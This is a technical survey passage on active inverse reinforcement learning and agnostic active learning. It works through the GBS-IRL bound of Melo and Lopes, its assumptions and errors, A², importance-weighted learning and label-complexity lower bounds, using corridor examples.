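GBS-IRL, which Melo and Lopes released as a preprint in 2013, extends Nowak's soft-decision search to agents with more than two actions and uses it to find a reward. Its theorem bounds the number of questions directly, whereas the guarantees for GBS and EC² compare the learner with the best possible strategy. The theorem requires the candidate rewards and the expert to meet several conditions.

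### The algorithm step by step

The learner starts with a complete model of the environment, a finite set of possible rewards, and a prior weight for each reward. It prepares in two steps:

1. Solve the decision process for each reward and record the action it prescribes in every state. This gives the set of candidates H, and |H| is their number.
2. Put two states in the same group if no candidate prescribes different actions in them.

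It then repeats the following steps for each question:

3. For every group, compute W, which is twice the weight behind the leading action minus 1. Call the lowest value c_t.
4. Look for two neighbouring groups (groups between which at most one candidate changes its action) that both have W above c_t but have different leading actions. If such a pair exists, choose one of the two groups at random.
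5. If no such pair exists, choose the group with the lowest W.
6. Ask the expert about a state in the chosen group.
7. Multiply each candidate's weight by q̂ if the candidate prescribes the action the expert named, and by b̂ if it doesn't. Rescale the weights to a total of 1.

The algorithm outputs the candidate with the largest weight. Melo and Lopes don't give a stopping rule, so the user has to decide how many questions to ask.

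In the corridor, each cell is its own group. Step 4 is Nowak's random choice between two cells with opposite predictions, which helps expose a wrong candidate that has most of the weight.

Like Nowak's rule, step 4 never applies in the corridor if read literally, because one of the two cells where the leading action changes always has the lowest W, so its W cannot be above c_t. The proof works if "above" is changed to "at least".

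### The theorem

The theorem assumes that:

- the true reward is among the candidates;
- every candidate prescribes exactly one action in each state;
- the expert names the correct action with probability q and each wrong action with probability b, independently of earlier answers;
- the learner overestimates the noise, so that b̂ is greater than b but still less than q̂;
- the problem is 1-neighborly.

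The probability that the learner names the wrong candidate after t questions is then at most

|H| · (1 − λ)ᵗ, where λ = ε · min{(1 − c*)/2, 1/4}

and ε = (q̂ − b̂)(q/q̂ − b/b̂).

Here ε measures progress per question and is unrelated to the target error ε of earlier sections. Since 1 − λ is less than e^(−λ), the risk of failure is at most δ once

t ≥ (1/λ) · ln(|H|/δ).

If the error rates differ between states, b̂ has to exceed the largest b across all states, and the bound uses the smallest ε. A single state with a high error rate can therefore greatly increase the number of questions required. If the expert errs 10% of the time in most of the corridor but 30% of the time in one cell, the theorem requires 277 questions for a 5% risk of failure, up from 58 with a 10% error rate everywhere, even with the best choice of b̂.

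The proof also requires equal prior weights, a condition missing from the printed theorem. With unequal weights, the bound should use 1/p₀ in place of |H|, where p₀ is the prior weight of the correct candidate. If the correct candidate has a prior weight of one in 10,000, the bound is the same as for 10,000 equally likely candidates, even if there are only 500 candidates.

With more than two actions, the coherence parameter becomes

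c* = max over a of min over P of max over h of Σ P(x) · h(x, a)

where P is again a set of probabilities for picking a state and h(x, a) is +1 if candidate h prescribes action a in state x and −1 otherwise. Nowak's absolute value is gone, so c* can be negative. In the corridor it is −1 instead of 0, because no candidate says "right" in cell 17 or "left" in cell 1. The bound is the same for both values, since c* affects λ only when it is above ½.

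### Why the odds shrink

The odds against the correct candidate are the total weight of the wrong candidates divided by the weight of the correct one. Each wrong candidate contributes one ratio to this sum. Suppose the learner asks about a state where a particular wrong candidate and the correct one prescribe different actions. There are three possible results:

- With probability q, the expert names the correct candidate's action, and the ratio is multiplied by b̂/q̂.
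- With probability b, the expert names the wrong candidate's action, and the ratio is multiplied by q̂/b̂.
- Otherwise the expert names a third action. Both weights are multiplied by b̂, and the ratio stays the same.

The average factor is therefore

q · b̂/q̂ + b · q̂/b̂ + (1 − q − b) = 1 − (q̂ − b̂)(q/q̂ − b/b̂) = 1 − ε.

If the two candidates prescribe the same action in that state, the ratio doesn't change whatever the expert answers. On average, then, a question multiplies the odds by 1 − εs, where s is the share of the wrong weight on candidates that disagree with the correct one there. (Melo and Lopes derive the same quantity from the total weight. One line of their appendix has q − b as the first factor where q̂ − b̂ belongs. In the corridor this would raise ε from 0.4 to 0.64 and wrongly cut the required number of questions from 58 to 37.)

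The rest of the proof shows that the learner's questions keep s from getting too small. If the lowest W is at most c*, no action in the most contested state has more than (1 + c*)/2 of the weight. The candidates that disagree with the correct one then have at least (1 − c*)/2 of the weight, so s is at least (1 − c*)/2.

If W is above c* everywhere, the leading action cannot be the same in every state, by the definition of c*. A chain of neighbours connects all the groups, so the leading action must change between two neighbours somewhere along it. The learner picks one of these two groups at random, and there are two cases:

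- The correct candidate disagrees with the leading action in at least one of the two groups. At least half of all the weight disagrees with the correct candidate there, and the learner picks that group with probability ½, so s is at least ¼ on average.
- The correct candidate agrees with the leading action in both groups. It must then be the one candidate that changes its action between them. Every wrong candidate prescribes the same action in both groups, so it disagrees with the correct candidate in at least one of them, and s is at least ½ on average.

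Each question therefore multiplies the expected odds by at most 1 − λ. The odds start at |H| − 1, so their expected value after t questions is below |H|(1 − λ)ᵗ. The learner can name a wrong candidate only if the correct one has at most half the weight, which means the odds are at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches 1 is at most its expected value, so the probability of naming a wrong candidate is also below |H|(1 − λ)ᵗ.

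### Why the learner has to overestimate the noise

When q̂ = q and b̂ = b, both fractions in the second factor of ε equal 1, so ε is zero and the theorem gives no bound. When b̂ = q̂, the answers don't change the weights at all, and ε is zero again. To find the best value in between, write s for b̂/q̂, which gives

ε = q + b − qs − b/s.

This is largest at s = √(b/q), where ε = (√q − √b)². In the corridor it gives b̂ = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, as in Nowak's theorem, with ε = 0.4. For a 5% risk of failure, the required number of questions depends on b̂ as follows:

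| Assumed error rate b̂ | ε | Questions required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (exact) | 0 | no bound |
| 0.11 | 0.08 | 290 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 | 85 |
| 0.25 (best) | 0.40 | 58 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 93 |

The best overestimate grows with the number of actions. If there are five actions and the expert errs 10% of the time, each wrong action has a probability of 0.025. The best choice is then b̂ = 0.1, so the learner should assume that the expert errs 40% of the time.

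Melo and Lopes gave the algorithm the expert's exact error rate in their experiments, so their theorem gives no convergence rate for any of the runs. The runs still went well, and an example with two candidates shows why. Suppose the candidates start at even odds and disagree in every state, and the expert errs 10% of the time. With the exact error rate, each correct answer divides the odds against the correct candidate by nine, and each mistake multiplies them by nine. The average factor is 0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. But if nine of the first ten answers are correct, which is typical, the odds fall to about 1 to 43 million.

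The average stays at 1 because of a few very bad runs. Ten mistakes in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, but they raise the odds to 3.5 billion, so this case alone adds 0.35 to the average. Markov's inequality uses only the average, so its bound does not reflect that almost every run has gone well.

In this example, the assumed error rate does not affect which candidate the learner names. With equal priors and a constant b̂ below q̂, the candidate with the most weight is the one that agrees with the most answers. Learners that assume error rates of 0.1 and 0.25 therefore name the same candidate after every answer, and after five answers each is wrong with probability 0.0086. The theorem gives a rate for only one of them because of a limitation in the proof.

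In larger problems, b̂ also affects which questions the learner asks, because it determines how far each answer moves the weights. A user who knows the true error rate can still keep the guarantee by having the learner choose its questions with b̂ = 0.25 and separately computing the exact probabilities from the same answers. With equal priors, the same candidate leads under both the learner's weights and the exact probabilities.

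Nowak noted the same pattern for two answers, where the best b̂ tends towards the midpoint between the true error rate and ½ as that rate approaches ½. At the best ratio, each answer multiplies the odds by the square root of the factor Bayes' rule would give. This smaller change keeps the rare bad runs from dominating the average.

Melo and Lopes also prove a weaker theorem, which shows that the learner eventually finds the correct candidate but gives no convergence rate. The theorem as stated allows b̂ = b, but its proof requires the expected odds to shrink strictly at every question. They don't when b̂ = b, so that case needs a different argument.

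### What the bound is good for

For the 16 gaps, the theorem requires 58 questions (55 without the step from 1 − λ to e^(−λ)), compared with 20 for repetition and an information limit of about 7.5. About three quarters of the excess over repetition comes from the factor ¼ in λ. If every question exposed half of the wrong weight, as an even split roughly does, 29 questions would be enough. Most of the remaining excess comes from Markov's inequality.

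The bound is therefore a poor way to plan an expert's time. It also sets a stricter target than many tasks need, because any wrong candidate counts as a failure, even one that differs from the correct candidate in a single unimportant state. A user who trusts the prior and the error rate can do better by computing the exact posterior and stopping when the leading candidate reaches a probability of 0.95.

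The bound is most useful for showing how the number of questions grows. If λ stays the same, doubling the number of candidates adds only about seven questions, and a million gaps need 169. The formula doesn't include the number of states, which fits the result of the driving experiment, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover that experiment.

When c* is above ½, λ depends on c* as well as the noise, although Melo and Lopes describe it as a constant that depends only on the noise. Suppose exactly one of 100 rooms has a leak, and the rooms open onto a hallway where the expert always says "move on". Only one candidate changes its action between the hallway and any given room, so the problem is 1-neighborly. But c* is 0.98, which reduces λ to 0.004, and the theorem requires 1,901 questions. With 1,000 rooms it requires about 24,800, which is 13 times as many questions for ten times as many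 candidates. The growth is therefore no longer logarithmic, and no learner could do much better on this problem.

When c* = 1, λ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. With one optimal action per state, this happens exactly when some candidate makes the same action optimal in every state. The delivery robot from an earlier section is an example, because turning left is optimal at all three junctions under candidate R1. The theorem gives no bound there, even though two questions are enough without noise.

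### Which tasks meet the conditions

The theorem does cover some useful tasks. Suppose a vehicle must choose between a left and a right route, and each candidate scores a route by a weighted sum of features such as time and cost. The learner may invent any pair of routes to ask about. Each candidate then divides the possible questions with a plane through the origin. Nowak shows that such problems are 1-neighborly, because crossing from one region of questions to the next changes only one candidate's answer, as long as no two candidates share a plane. The learner can also swap the two routes in any question, which reverses every candidate's answer, so c* is at most 0. With 1,000 candidates, a 10% error rate and b̂ = 0.25, 100 questions are enough to reduce the risk of failure to 5%.

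Restricting the questions can break this condition. Nowak gives an example with only three questions and six candidates, where any two questions get different answers from four of the candidates. To check the condition before asking anything, a user can link every two groups of states whose answers differ under at most one candidate, then test whether the links connect all the groups.

Most navigation tasks fail this check. On an empty 30 × 30 grid where the goal could be in any cell, moving one column to the right changes the set of optimal actions for every goal in the old column and the new one. Neighbouring questions therefore differ on 60 of the 900 candidates, which resembles the cases in *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems*, where they also differ on many candidates. The random decision processes in the 2013 experiments almost certainly failed the check too, since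 passing would have required two states to have the same optimal actions under at least 499 of 500 random rewards.

A small change to the corridor breaks the condition. If the dock is in one of the 17 cells instead of a gap, and "stay" is added as a third action, two candidates change their action between cells 8 and 9. The one with the dock in cell 8 changes from "stay" to "left", and the one with the dock in cell 9 changes from "right" to "stay". The theorem no longer applies, though the task is no harder. The proof would still work if the learner treated adjacent cells as neighbours. It only needs every wrong candidate to disagree with the correct one in at least one of the two cells when the correct one changes its action between them, and that is true here.

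Unique optimal actions are also uncommon in navigation. On an open grid, a robot that has to go both up and right can usually start with either move. Melo and Lopes acknowledge that the tasks in their own experiments had several optimal actions in some states.

The theorem's assumptions about the expert's errors can be relaxed. It treats all wrong actions as equally likely, but it still holds for uneven errors if b is the probability of the most likely wrong action. The answers don't have to be fully independent either. The calculation only requires that, whatever the expert answered before, each answer is correct with probability at least q and each wrong action has a probability of at most b. The theorem therefore still applies to an expert who gets tired, as long as these limits hold until the end of the session. Under persistent noise, they fail as soon as the learner repeats a question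 that the expert got wrong.

The correct reward may also be missing if the learner draws its candidates at random from the prior. The sample only needs to include a reward that prescribes the same actions as the correct one. If such rewards have a combined prior probability of m, the learner needs about 3/m samples to include one with 95% probability. With 500 samples, m must therefore be at least 0.6%. A larger sample requires few extra questions because the bound grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. At λ = 0.1, a thousand times as many candidates add 69 questions to the bound. A larger sample also takes more computing time, since the learner must solve a decision process for each candidate. If no candidate is correct, the proof fails at the start because it follows the weight of the correct candidate.

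Solving those decision processes also requires knowing the transition probabilities. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), consider this too strong an assumption for many applications, where the agent can learn about the environment only by acting in it. GBS-IRL also assumes that the expert can answer questions about any state the learner picks, even one that is hard to reach in practice.

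### Versions for when the conditions fail

For problems that aren't 1-neighborly, Melo and Lopes propose a second version of GBS-IRL, which drops step 4 and always asks about the state with the lowest W. Its bound has the same form, with λ = ε(1 − c*)/2, but holds only while W is at most c* in some state.

This restriction is severe because if any candidate has weight p, the action it prescribes has at least that much support in every state, so W is at least 2p − 1 everywhere. Once p exceeds (1 + c*)/2, no state meets the requirement. With c* = ½, for example, the guarantee no longer applies once one candidate has more than three quarters of the weight, whether or not it is the correct one. The corollary therefore describes how fast the learner progresses early on, but it cannot show that the final answer is right with high probability.

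A third version allows several optimal actions per state. It counts an answer in a candidate's favour if the expert names any action that is optimal under that candidate. Now q is the probability that the expert names any optimal action and b is the probability that the expert names any other action, so they add up to 1. Ties make it easier for c* to reach 1, since it is enough for one candidate to have the same action among the best in every state. The learner therefore aims only to find at least one optimal action in each state, rather than to identify the reward or all the optimal actions. It stops when W reaches a threshold ĉ in every state, which is meant to show that it has achieved this aim, and returns the candidate with the most weight.

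Melo and Lopes state that their earlier results carry over to this version with the new values of q̂ and b̂. That isn't true in general, because the proof uses the fact that the weights behind the different actions add up to 1, which is no longer the case when candidates allow ties. A junction with three equally likely candidates shows what can go wrong. Candidate A makes only "left" optimal, B makes only "right" optimal, and C makes both optimal. A is correct, the learner assumes q̂ = 0.75 and b̂ = 0.25, and the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the expert says "right" by mistake and then "left" three times:

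| Answer | A | B | C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| right (wrong) | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| left | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| left | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The learner stops and returns C, which wrongly treats "right" as optimal. However many more questions the learner asks, A can never gain on C, because a correct answer raises both weights by the same factor and every mistake favours C. The learner has still found the correct action, because "left" has 97% of the weight. The agent is therefore safer taking the action with the most weight in each state than following the candidate that the algorithm returns.

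Melo and Lopes point out that another way to deal with several actions is to ask "Is action a optimal in state x?" This question has only two answers, so Nowak's theorem applies directly if its conditions hold. They hold in the corridor with the dock in a cell. The answers to "Is 'right' optimal in cell 8?" and "Is 'right' optimal in cell 9?" differ only if the dock is in cell 9, and similar links connect all the other questions. Under every candidate, exactly one of "Is 'right' optimal in cell 1?" and "Is 'left' optimal in cell 2?" is true, so c* is 0. If the expert errs 10% of the time, 59 yes-or-no questions are enough for a 5% risk of failure. However, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information, compared with about 1.02 for an open question with three possible actions.

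The expert could also give the reward of a state instead of naming an action. In Melo and Lopes's version of this, the learner first finds the state it would normally ask about and groups the candidates by the action they prescribe there. It then asks for the reward of whichever state best separates these groups. Melo and Lopes give no bound for this version. On a grid of 190 cells with a reward only at the goal, the learner learned slowly because most answers were zero, and choosing the questions actively helped only a little. With a shaped reward, which gives information in every state, even random questions led to the goal very quickly.

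### Whether GBS-IRL was the first of its kind

Melo and Lopes claim that, to the best of their knowledge, GBS-IRL was the first active IRL algorithm with a proved sample-complexity bound. This is consistent with the earlier work they review. The active IRL rules of 2009 and 2011 had no such bound. Ross and colleagues (2011) and Judah and colleagues (2012) had proved bounds for active or interactive imitation, but their learners copied the expert's actions directly and did not infer a reward. As Melo and Lopes note, the theorem contains nothing specific to rewards. Once the learner has computed the candidates' actions, the same bound applies to any classification problem that meets the conditions.

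They also claim that GBS-IRL was the first aggressive active learning algorithm for non-separable data with more than two classes, in response to Dasgupta's 2011 remark that only mellow schemes were known to work on non-separable data. But Dasgupta calls a problem non-separable whenever even the best candidate makes some errors, which includes problems where no candidate is correct. He considers an algorithm successful if its error is close to that of the best candidate. GBS-IRL is guaranteed to work only when a correct candidate exists and the answers are noisy, so it solves only part of the problem he described.

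Nowak had already proved that an aggressive method works with noisy answers when there are two classes, and Melo and Lopes extended this to more classes. The EC² algorithm of 2010 was also aggressive and handled noisy answers, and its construction does not limit questions to two answers. But its guarantee is relative to the best strategy, while GBS-IRL has a direct bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates when c* is not close to 1. The claim is defensible only if it refers to a direct bound like this.

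Melo and Lopes also suggest that Golovin and Krause's theory of adaptive submodularity makes GBS-IRL near-optimal, but they don't prove it. They rely on strong adaptive monotonicity, which requires that no answer lower the expected value of the objective. Noisy answers can lower it. If one candidate has 90% of the weight and an answer contradicts it, the weights become more even and the learner becomes less likely to name the correct candidate. Their argument therefore fails as stated, and the theorem with λ remains the main guarantee for GBS-IRL.

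## What can be guaranteed when no candidate fits the expert

The theorem for GBS-IRL gives no guarantee if every candidate is wrong. The learner can then only look for the candidate that is wrong least often. The best candidate's error, ν, is the share of states in which its label differs from the expert's answer. In the agnostic setting, the learner succeeds if it finds a candidate with an error of at most ν + ε. With docks in gaps 4 and 12 of the 17-cell corridor, ν is 4/17, or 24%.

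Which candidate is best depends on how often the agent meets each state. If the robot spends most of its time in cells 1 to 8, gap 4 is better than gap 12, which is wrong in cells 5 to 8. Most of the results below therefore assume that the learner can draw states at random with these frequencies. They also assume two labels, so they apply directly only to tasks with two actions.

### Four kinds of unreliable expert

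How many labels active learning can save depends on the kind of mistakes the expert makes. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds on the number of labels needed under several noise conditions. Most of the theory deals with four conditions, which range from mild to severe.

With a constant error rate, the expert errs with the same probability b in every state, for example by occasionally pressing the wrong key. A correct candidate exists, and in a long corridor the learner still needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels, as the section on noisy binary search showed.

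Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the error rate may differ between states but never exceeds some limit b_max below ½. An expert who is less careful in badly lit parts of the corridor would fit. GBS-IRL's theorem also covers this case. The number of labels required is about 1/(1 − 2b_max)² times the number for a perfect expert. This factor is 1.6 for a limit of 10%, 6.25 for 30% and 100 for 45%.

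Exponential savings in labels are possible with a noisy expert only if they are possible with a perfect one. Hanneke and Yang analyze when this happens using the star number, which is defined by comparing a reference candidate with the others. It is the size of the largest set of states in which, for each state, some other candidate differs from the reference at that state and at no other state in the set. The star number is 2 for the corridor (the cells on either side of the dock), 100 for the 100 rooms with at most one leak, and infinite for flat cuts in two or more dimensions. Hanneke and Yang proved that if it is finite, order log(1/ε) labels are enough under bounded noise, up to further logarithmic factors. If it is infinite, some distributions of states require order 1/ε labels even with a perfect expert.

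Tsybakov noise allows the expert's error rate to be arbitrarily close to ½ in some states, provided that those states are rare. The share of states with an error rate within t of ½ must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer states where the expert is nearly guessing. This is a natural model of an expert who is reliable when one action is clearly better and unsure when two actions are almost equally good.

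For example, suppose a corridor has length 1, with the dock in the middle, and at distance x from the dock the expert answers correctly with probability ½ + x. The share of states within t of a coin toss is 2t, so α is ½. A guess that misses the dock by Δ has an excess error of Δ², because its error rate exceeds the minimum by 2x at each distance x up to Δ. To bring the excess below ε, the learner must locate the dock to within √ε. At that distance the expert is right with probability ½ + √ε, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε answers to tell which way the expert leans. If the learner instead receives labels for random states, only a fraction of order √ε of them come from this stretch, so it needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 labels. For ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, choosing the states reduces the number of labels from a million to 10,000, which is a large saving but no longer an exponential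 one.

Hanneke and Yang found that active learning always has a better rate than passive learning under Tsybakov noise, even if the star number is infinite. When α is at most ½, all sets of candidates with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels. Their learner asks about many similar states until the majority answer is clear, which works even if the expert would give the same answer each time a question was repeated. It also limits how many questions it asks about groups of states where the expert is close to guessing.

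Under agnostic noise, the only condition on the expert is that the best candidate has error ν. The expert with two docks is an example, despite never making a mistake. In this setting, exponential savings in questions are possible only when ε is not much smaller than ν.

| Condition | Correct candidate? | Example of an expert | Labels needed in a long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | yes | sometimes presses the wrong key | order log(1/ε) |
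| Bounded noise | yes | less careful in dark cells | order log(1/ε)/(1 − 2b_max)² |
| Tsybakov noise | yes | almost guesses near the dock | order 1/ε^(2−2α) |
| Agnostic noise | not necessarily | has two docks in mind | order ν²/ε² + log(1/ε) |

The last column leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

### Why precision costs ν²/ε² labels

Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that the term ν²/ε² is unavoidable. For any set of candidates and any ν greater than ε, there is an expert for whom every active learner needs at least on the order of ν²/ε² labels to succeed more than half the time. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raised this lower bound to dν²/ε², where d is the VC dimension, for ν between 2ε and ¼.

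Their proof uses an expert who slightly prefers one answer in several states. For example, with d = 10, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, one state makes up 76% of all cases, and its correct answer is obvious. Nine others share the remaining 24%, and in each of them the expert gives one answer 58% of the time and the other 42%. The best candidate picks the more common answer in all nine, so its error is 0.24 × 0.42, or about 10%. A learner that picks the less common answer in a quarter of these cases has an error about one percentage point higher, which is the most that ε allows.

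To identify the more common answer in one such state with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 95 answers, so it needs around 850 for all nine. No clever choice of states helps, because the learner may already ask about any of the nine as often as it likes. A passive learner would need about four times as many labels, since three quarters of them would come from the state with the obvious answer. (The constant in the published proof is very small. Taken literally, the bound requires only about 10 questions here, so it describes growth and is no use for planning.)

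The amount of precision the user demands therefore matters a great deal:

| Best error ν | Allowed excess ε | Active: ν²/ε² | Passive: ν/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Both columns omit a factor of d and constant factors. With ν = ε = 0.1, neither lower bound applies, and the logarithmic term can dominate, but the user has to accept an error of up to 20%. With ε = 0.01 and the same ν, the learner needs at least on the order of 100 labels per dimension, and active learning can reduce the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν, or ten.

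The argument can also hold when the expert's answers are fixed rather than random. Each of the nine states could stand for thousands of similar states, with the expert giving the "right" answer in 58% of them. The learner would still have to sample these states to find the majority answer. But in a small environment with fixed answers, the learner can ask about every state. In the 17-cell corridor with two docks, it can identify the best candidate exactly with 17 questions, whatever number the formula gives.

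### A²: deleting candidates only when the evidence is clear

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, presented A² as the first active learning algorithm that works with arbitrary noise. It is a cautious version of CAL, the mellow learner that deletes a candidate at its first mistake. A² works in rounds:

1. Find the region of disagreement, the states to which at least two remaining candidates give different labels.
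2. Draw random states from this region and ask the expert about them.
3. Use the answers to compute a lower and an upper limit on each candidate's error in the region.
4. Delete every candidate whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
5. If the region has shrunk to half its size, start a new round with fresh answers. Otherwise, draw more states.

The learner multiplies the size of the region by the gap between the smallest upper limit and the smallest lower limit, and stops when the product is at most ε. It then returns the candidate with the smallest upper limit.

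Multiplying by the size of the region saves labels because all remaining candidates agree outside it, so errors there cannot affect which one is best. If the region covers 10% of states and ε is 0.01, the learner needs to measure errors inside the region only to within 0.1. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so this can take about a hundred times fewer answers than measuring the overall error to within 0.01.

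In the corridor with two docks, all candidates agree on cells 1 and 17, so A² samples the other 15. With enough answers, it deletes every gap except 4 and 12. These two are tied, so A² keeps both until the limits are tight enough and then returns one. A² would need far more than 17 questions, because it draws cells at random and needs many answers to distinguish a candidate that is wrong in four cells from one that is wrong in five. A² is useful when there are too many states to ask about each one.

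Balcan and colleagues proved that A² never needs many more labels than passive learning. For thresholds on a line, they proved that it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, if ε is at least about 16 times ν. With ν = 0.1, ε would have to be at least about 1.6, which is impossible because an error cannot exceed 1. Later analyses, which use the disagreement coefficient, removed this requirement.

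### The disagreement coefficient and the method of 2007

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007) do the same thing without listing candidates or computing limits for each. When a new state arrives, the learner runs an ordinary learning algorithm twice, once to find the candidate with the fewest mistakes among those that label the state "right", and once to find the best among those that label it "left". If one of the two makes clearly more mistakes on the expert's earlier answers, the learner records the other's label without asking. Otherwise it asks the expert.

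Every later candidate must agree with the labels the learner has recorded, but may contradict some of the expert's answers. With high probability, a recorded label is the one the best candidate gives. It is not a prediction of the expert's answer, which in an agnostic problem might well have been different.

As with CAL, the number of questions depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, which compares the size of the region of disagreement with the candidates' distance r from the correct one. When no candidate is correct, r is measured from the best one, and only distances of at least about ν + ε matter. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* and similar work still compute θ for particular sets of candidates.

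The label bound follows from a short calculation. Wherever two candidates differ, one of them must be wrong, so a candidate with error at most ν + ε differs from the best one in at most 2ν + ε of the states. The region of disagreement therefore shrinks to about θ(2ν + ε) of all states, but not necessarily further. A passive learner needs order dν/ε² labels when ε is smaller than ν, and the mellow learner asks for only this fraction of them. Including the questions it asks before it reaches that stage, it needs order

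θ · d · (ν²/ε² + 1)

labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The bound that Hanneke proved for A² in 2007 has θ² instead of θ.)

In a long corridor, θ is 2. With ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the learner ends up asking about as much as 42% of the states it meets, so it may save only a little more than half of the labels. With ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that share falls to roughly 4%. For the cleaning robot with an unknown short stretch, where θ is at least 100, the region of disagreement can remain the entire corridor, in which case the learner saves no labels.

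Beygelzimer and colleagues give the same result in another form. If θ is bounded, the 2007 method asks order νT + d log² T questions about T states. The lower bound implies that the νT term is unavoidable. When the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, the learner has to keep asking about roughly 10% of states, up to a constant factor, to keep improving.

### Why greedy learners can settle on a poor candidate

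A² can compare candidates fairly because it draws random states from the region of disagreement. A candidate that makes more mistakes there also makes more mistakes overall, since the remaining candidates agree everywhere else. An aggressive learner instead asks about a few chosen states, and Balcan and colleagues point out that a candidate that does badly on those states may still be the best overall.

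One fixed mistake is enough to show this. Suppose the dock is in gap 16 of the 17-cell corridor, but the expert's map has a misprint at cell 9, so the expert always says "left" there. Gap 16 disagrees with the expert only in that cell. Plain halving asks about cell 9 first and settles on gap 8, which disagrees with the expert in seven cells, just as it would after a chance mistake at cell 9.

Soft weights don't help here, because the learner ends up asking only about cells 8 and 9. Every answer there agrees with gap 8, so gap 8's weight approaches 1, even though an answer about any of cells 10 to 16 would have been evidence against it.

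Balcan and colleagues also note that most active learning strategies are "noise seeking", because the most informative states are often those where the expert is least reliable. In the corridor with Tsybakov noise, the learner asks mostly about states close to the dock, where the expert is almost guessing.

Weighting the answers corrects the bias without going back to uniform sampling. Beygelzimer and colleagues ask about each arriving state with some probability p and give the answer a weight of 1/p, so an answer in a state with p = 0.1 counts ten times. The weighted number of mistakes gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's error. They proved that if p never falls below a fixed minimum p_min, the learner approaches the best candidate for any expert. However, their proof allows for up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as passive learning needs, which is 200 times as many when p_min =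 0.1.

The experiments went much better than this. With ten decision trees as candidates and a minimum of 0.1, the learner asked for between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error was at most 0.8 percentage points higher than that of a passive learner with all the labels, and lower on two of the datasets. No tree is guaranteed to be correct on these datasets, so the results are a better guide to ordinary problems than the exponential savings in the corridor.

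### What aggressive methods can still do

To handle non-separable data with ALuMA, Gonen and colleagues make the data separable. They add one coordinate for each state in the pool, which is nonzero only for that state. A linear candidate can then fit the general pattern with the original coordinates and correct individual exceptions with the added ones.

The method needs an upper bound on how far the best linear candidate falls short of the desired margin ρ. The shortfall for each state (the hinge loss) is the amount by which the candidate misses ρ, or zero if it gives the right label with a margin of at least ρ. Let H be the sum of the squared shortfalls. With the best scaling of the extra coordinates, the new data are separable with a margin of ρ/(1 + √H). For example, if ρ is 0.1 and 25 states are on the wrong side by 0.1, each of them has a shortfall of 0.2. If the other states have none,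 H is 1 and the margin drops to 0.05. Gonen and colleagues then compress the longer vectors with a random projection and run ALuMA as before.

The guarantee compares ALuMA with the best strategy for the new representation, which may need many more questions than the original problem suggests. Before the compression, the extra coordinates allow candidates to produce every possible labelling of the pool, so a learner that has to get every label right must ask about every state. The compression reduces the number of possible labellings, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the best strategy will then need. The theorem therefore doesn't give a small label bound for agnostic learning. ALuMA is still useful as a heuristic, since it saved labels in experiments where the best candidate's error was low.

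A mellow learner asks about a state if any two remaining candidates disagree there, even when every possible mistake would be negligible. The learner in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2014) instead builds a predictor that may abstain, and asks only about states where the predictor abstains. The predictor abstains in as few states as possible while staying within a small allowed error of every remaining candidate.

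In the leaking-rooms example, with 100 rooms and at most one leak, the region of disagreement contains every room. But a predictor that outputs "move on" for every room differs from each candidate in at most one room, so if the allowed error is 1%, it never needs to abstain and the learner asks no questions. Zhang and Chaudhuri's learner keeps the agnostic guarantee because it still samples at random within the chosen region.

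More recent methods choose among the states in the region of disagreement. *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* (2021) looks for the subset of states whose labels best identify the best candidate. It also addresses a practical weakness of the earlier algorithms, whose limits on the candidates' errors are so loose that many implementations replace part of them with a constant. This constant controls how aggressive the learner is, and users have no good way to set it before seeing a lot of data.

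A learner can also save labels by leaving some states undecided. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) counts an abstention as slightly better than a random guess. Under this measure, its algorithm achieves exponential savings in labels without any low-noise condition, and it abstains only where the expert's answers are close to evenly split. In the example behind the lower bound, the best candidate is wrong 42% of the time in the nine difficult states. If an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, leaving all nine undecided gives a lower expected error than finding the more common answers, so the 850 questions become unnecessary. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extends the approach to neural networks. These savings don't contradict the lower bound, because the learner no longer has to name an action in every state. An agent can use this approach only if it can do something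 acceptable when it abstains, such as handing control to the expert.

### Does active learning always help?

Until recently, the general agnostic bounds left open whether active learning helps at all in difficult cases. The factor θ can be as large as about 1/(ν + ε), which makes θdν²/ε² no better than the passive rate of dν/ε². *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) showed that, for noise-free problems, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for all nontrivial targets and distributions. In 2014, Hanneke and Yang removed the extra factor for noisy experts when a correct candidate exists, but left the agnostic case open.

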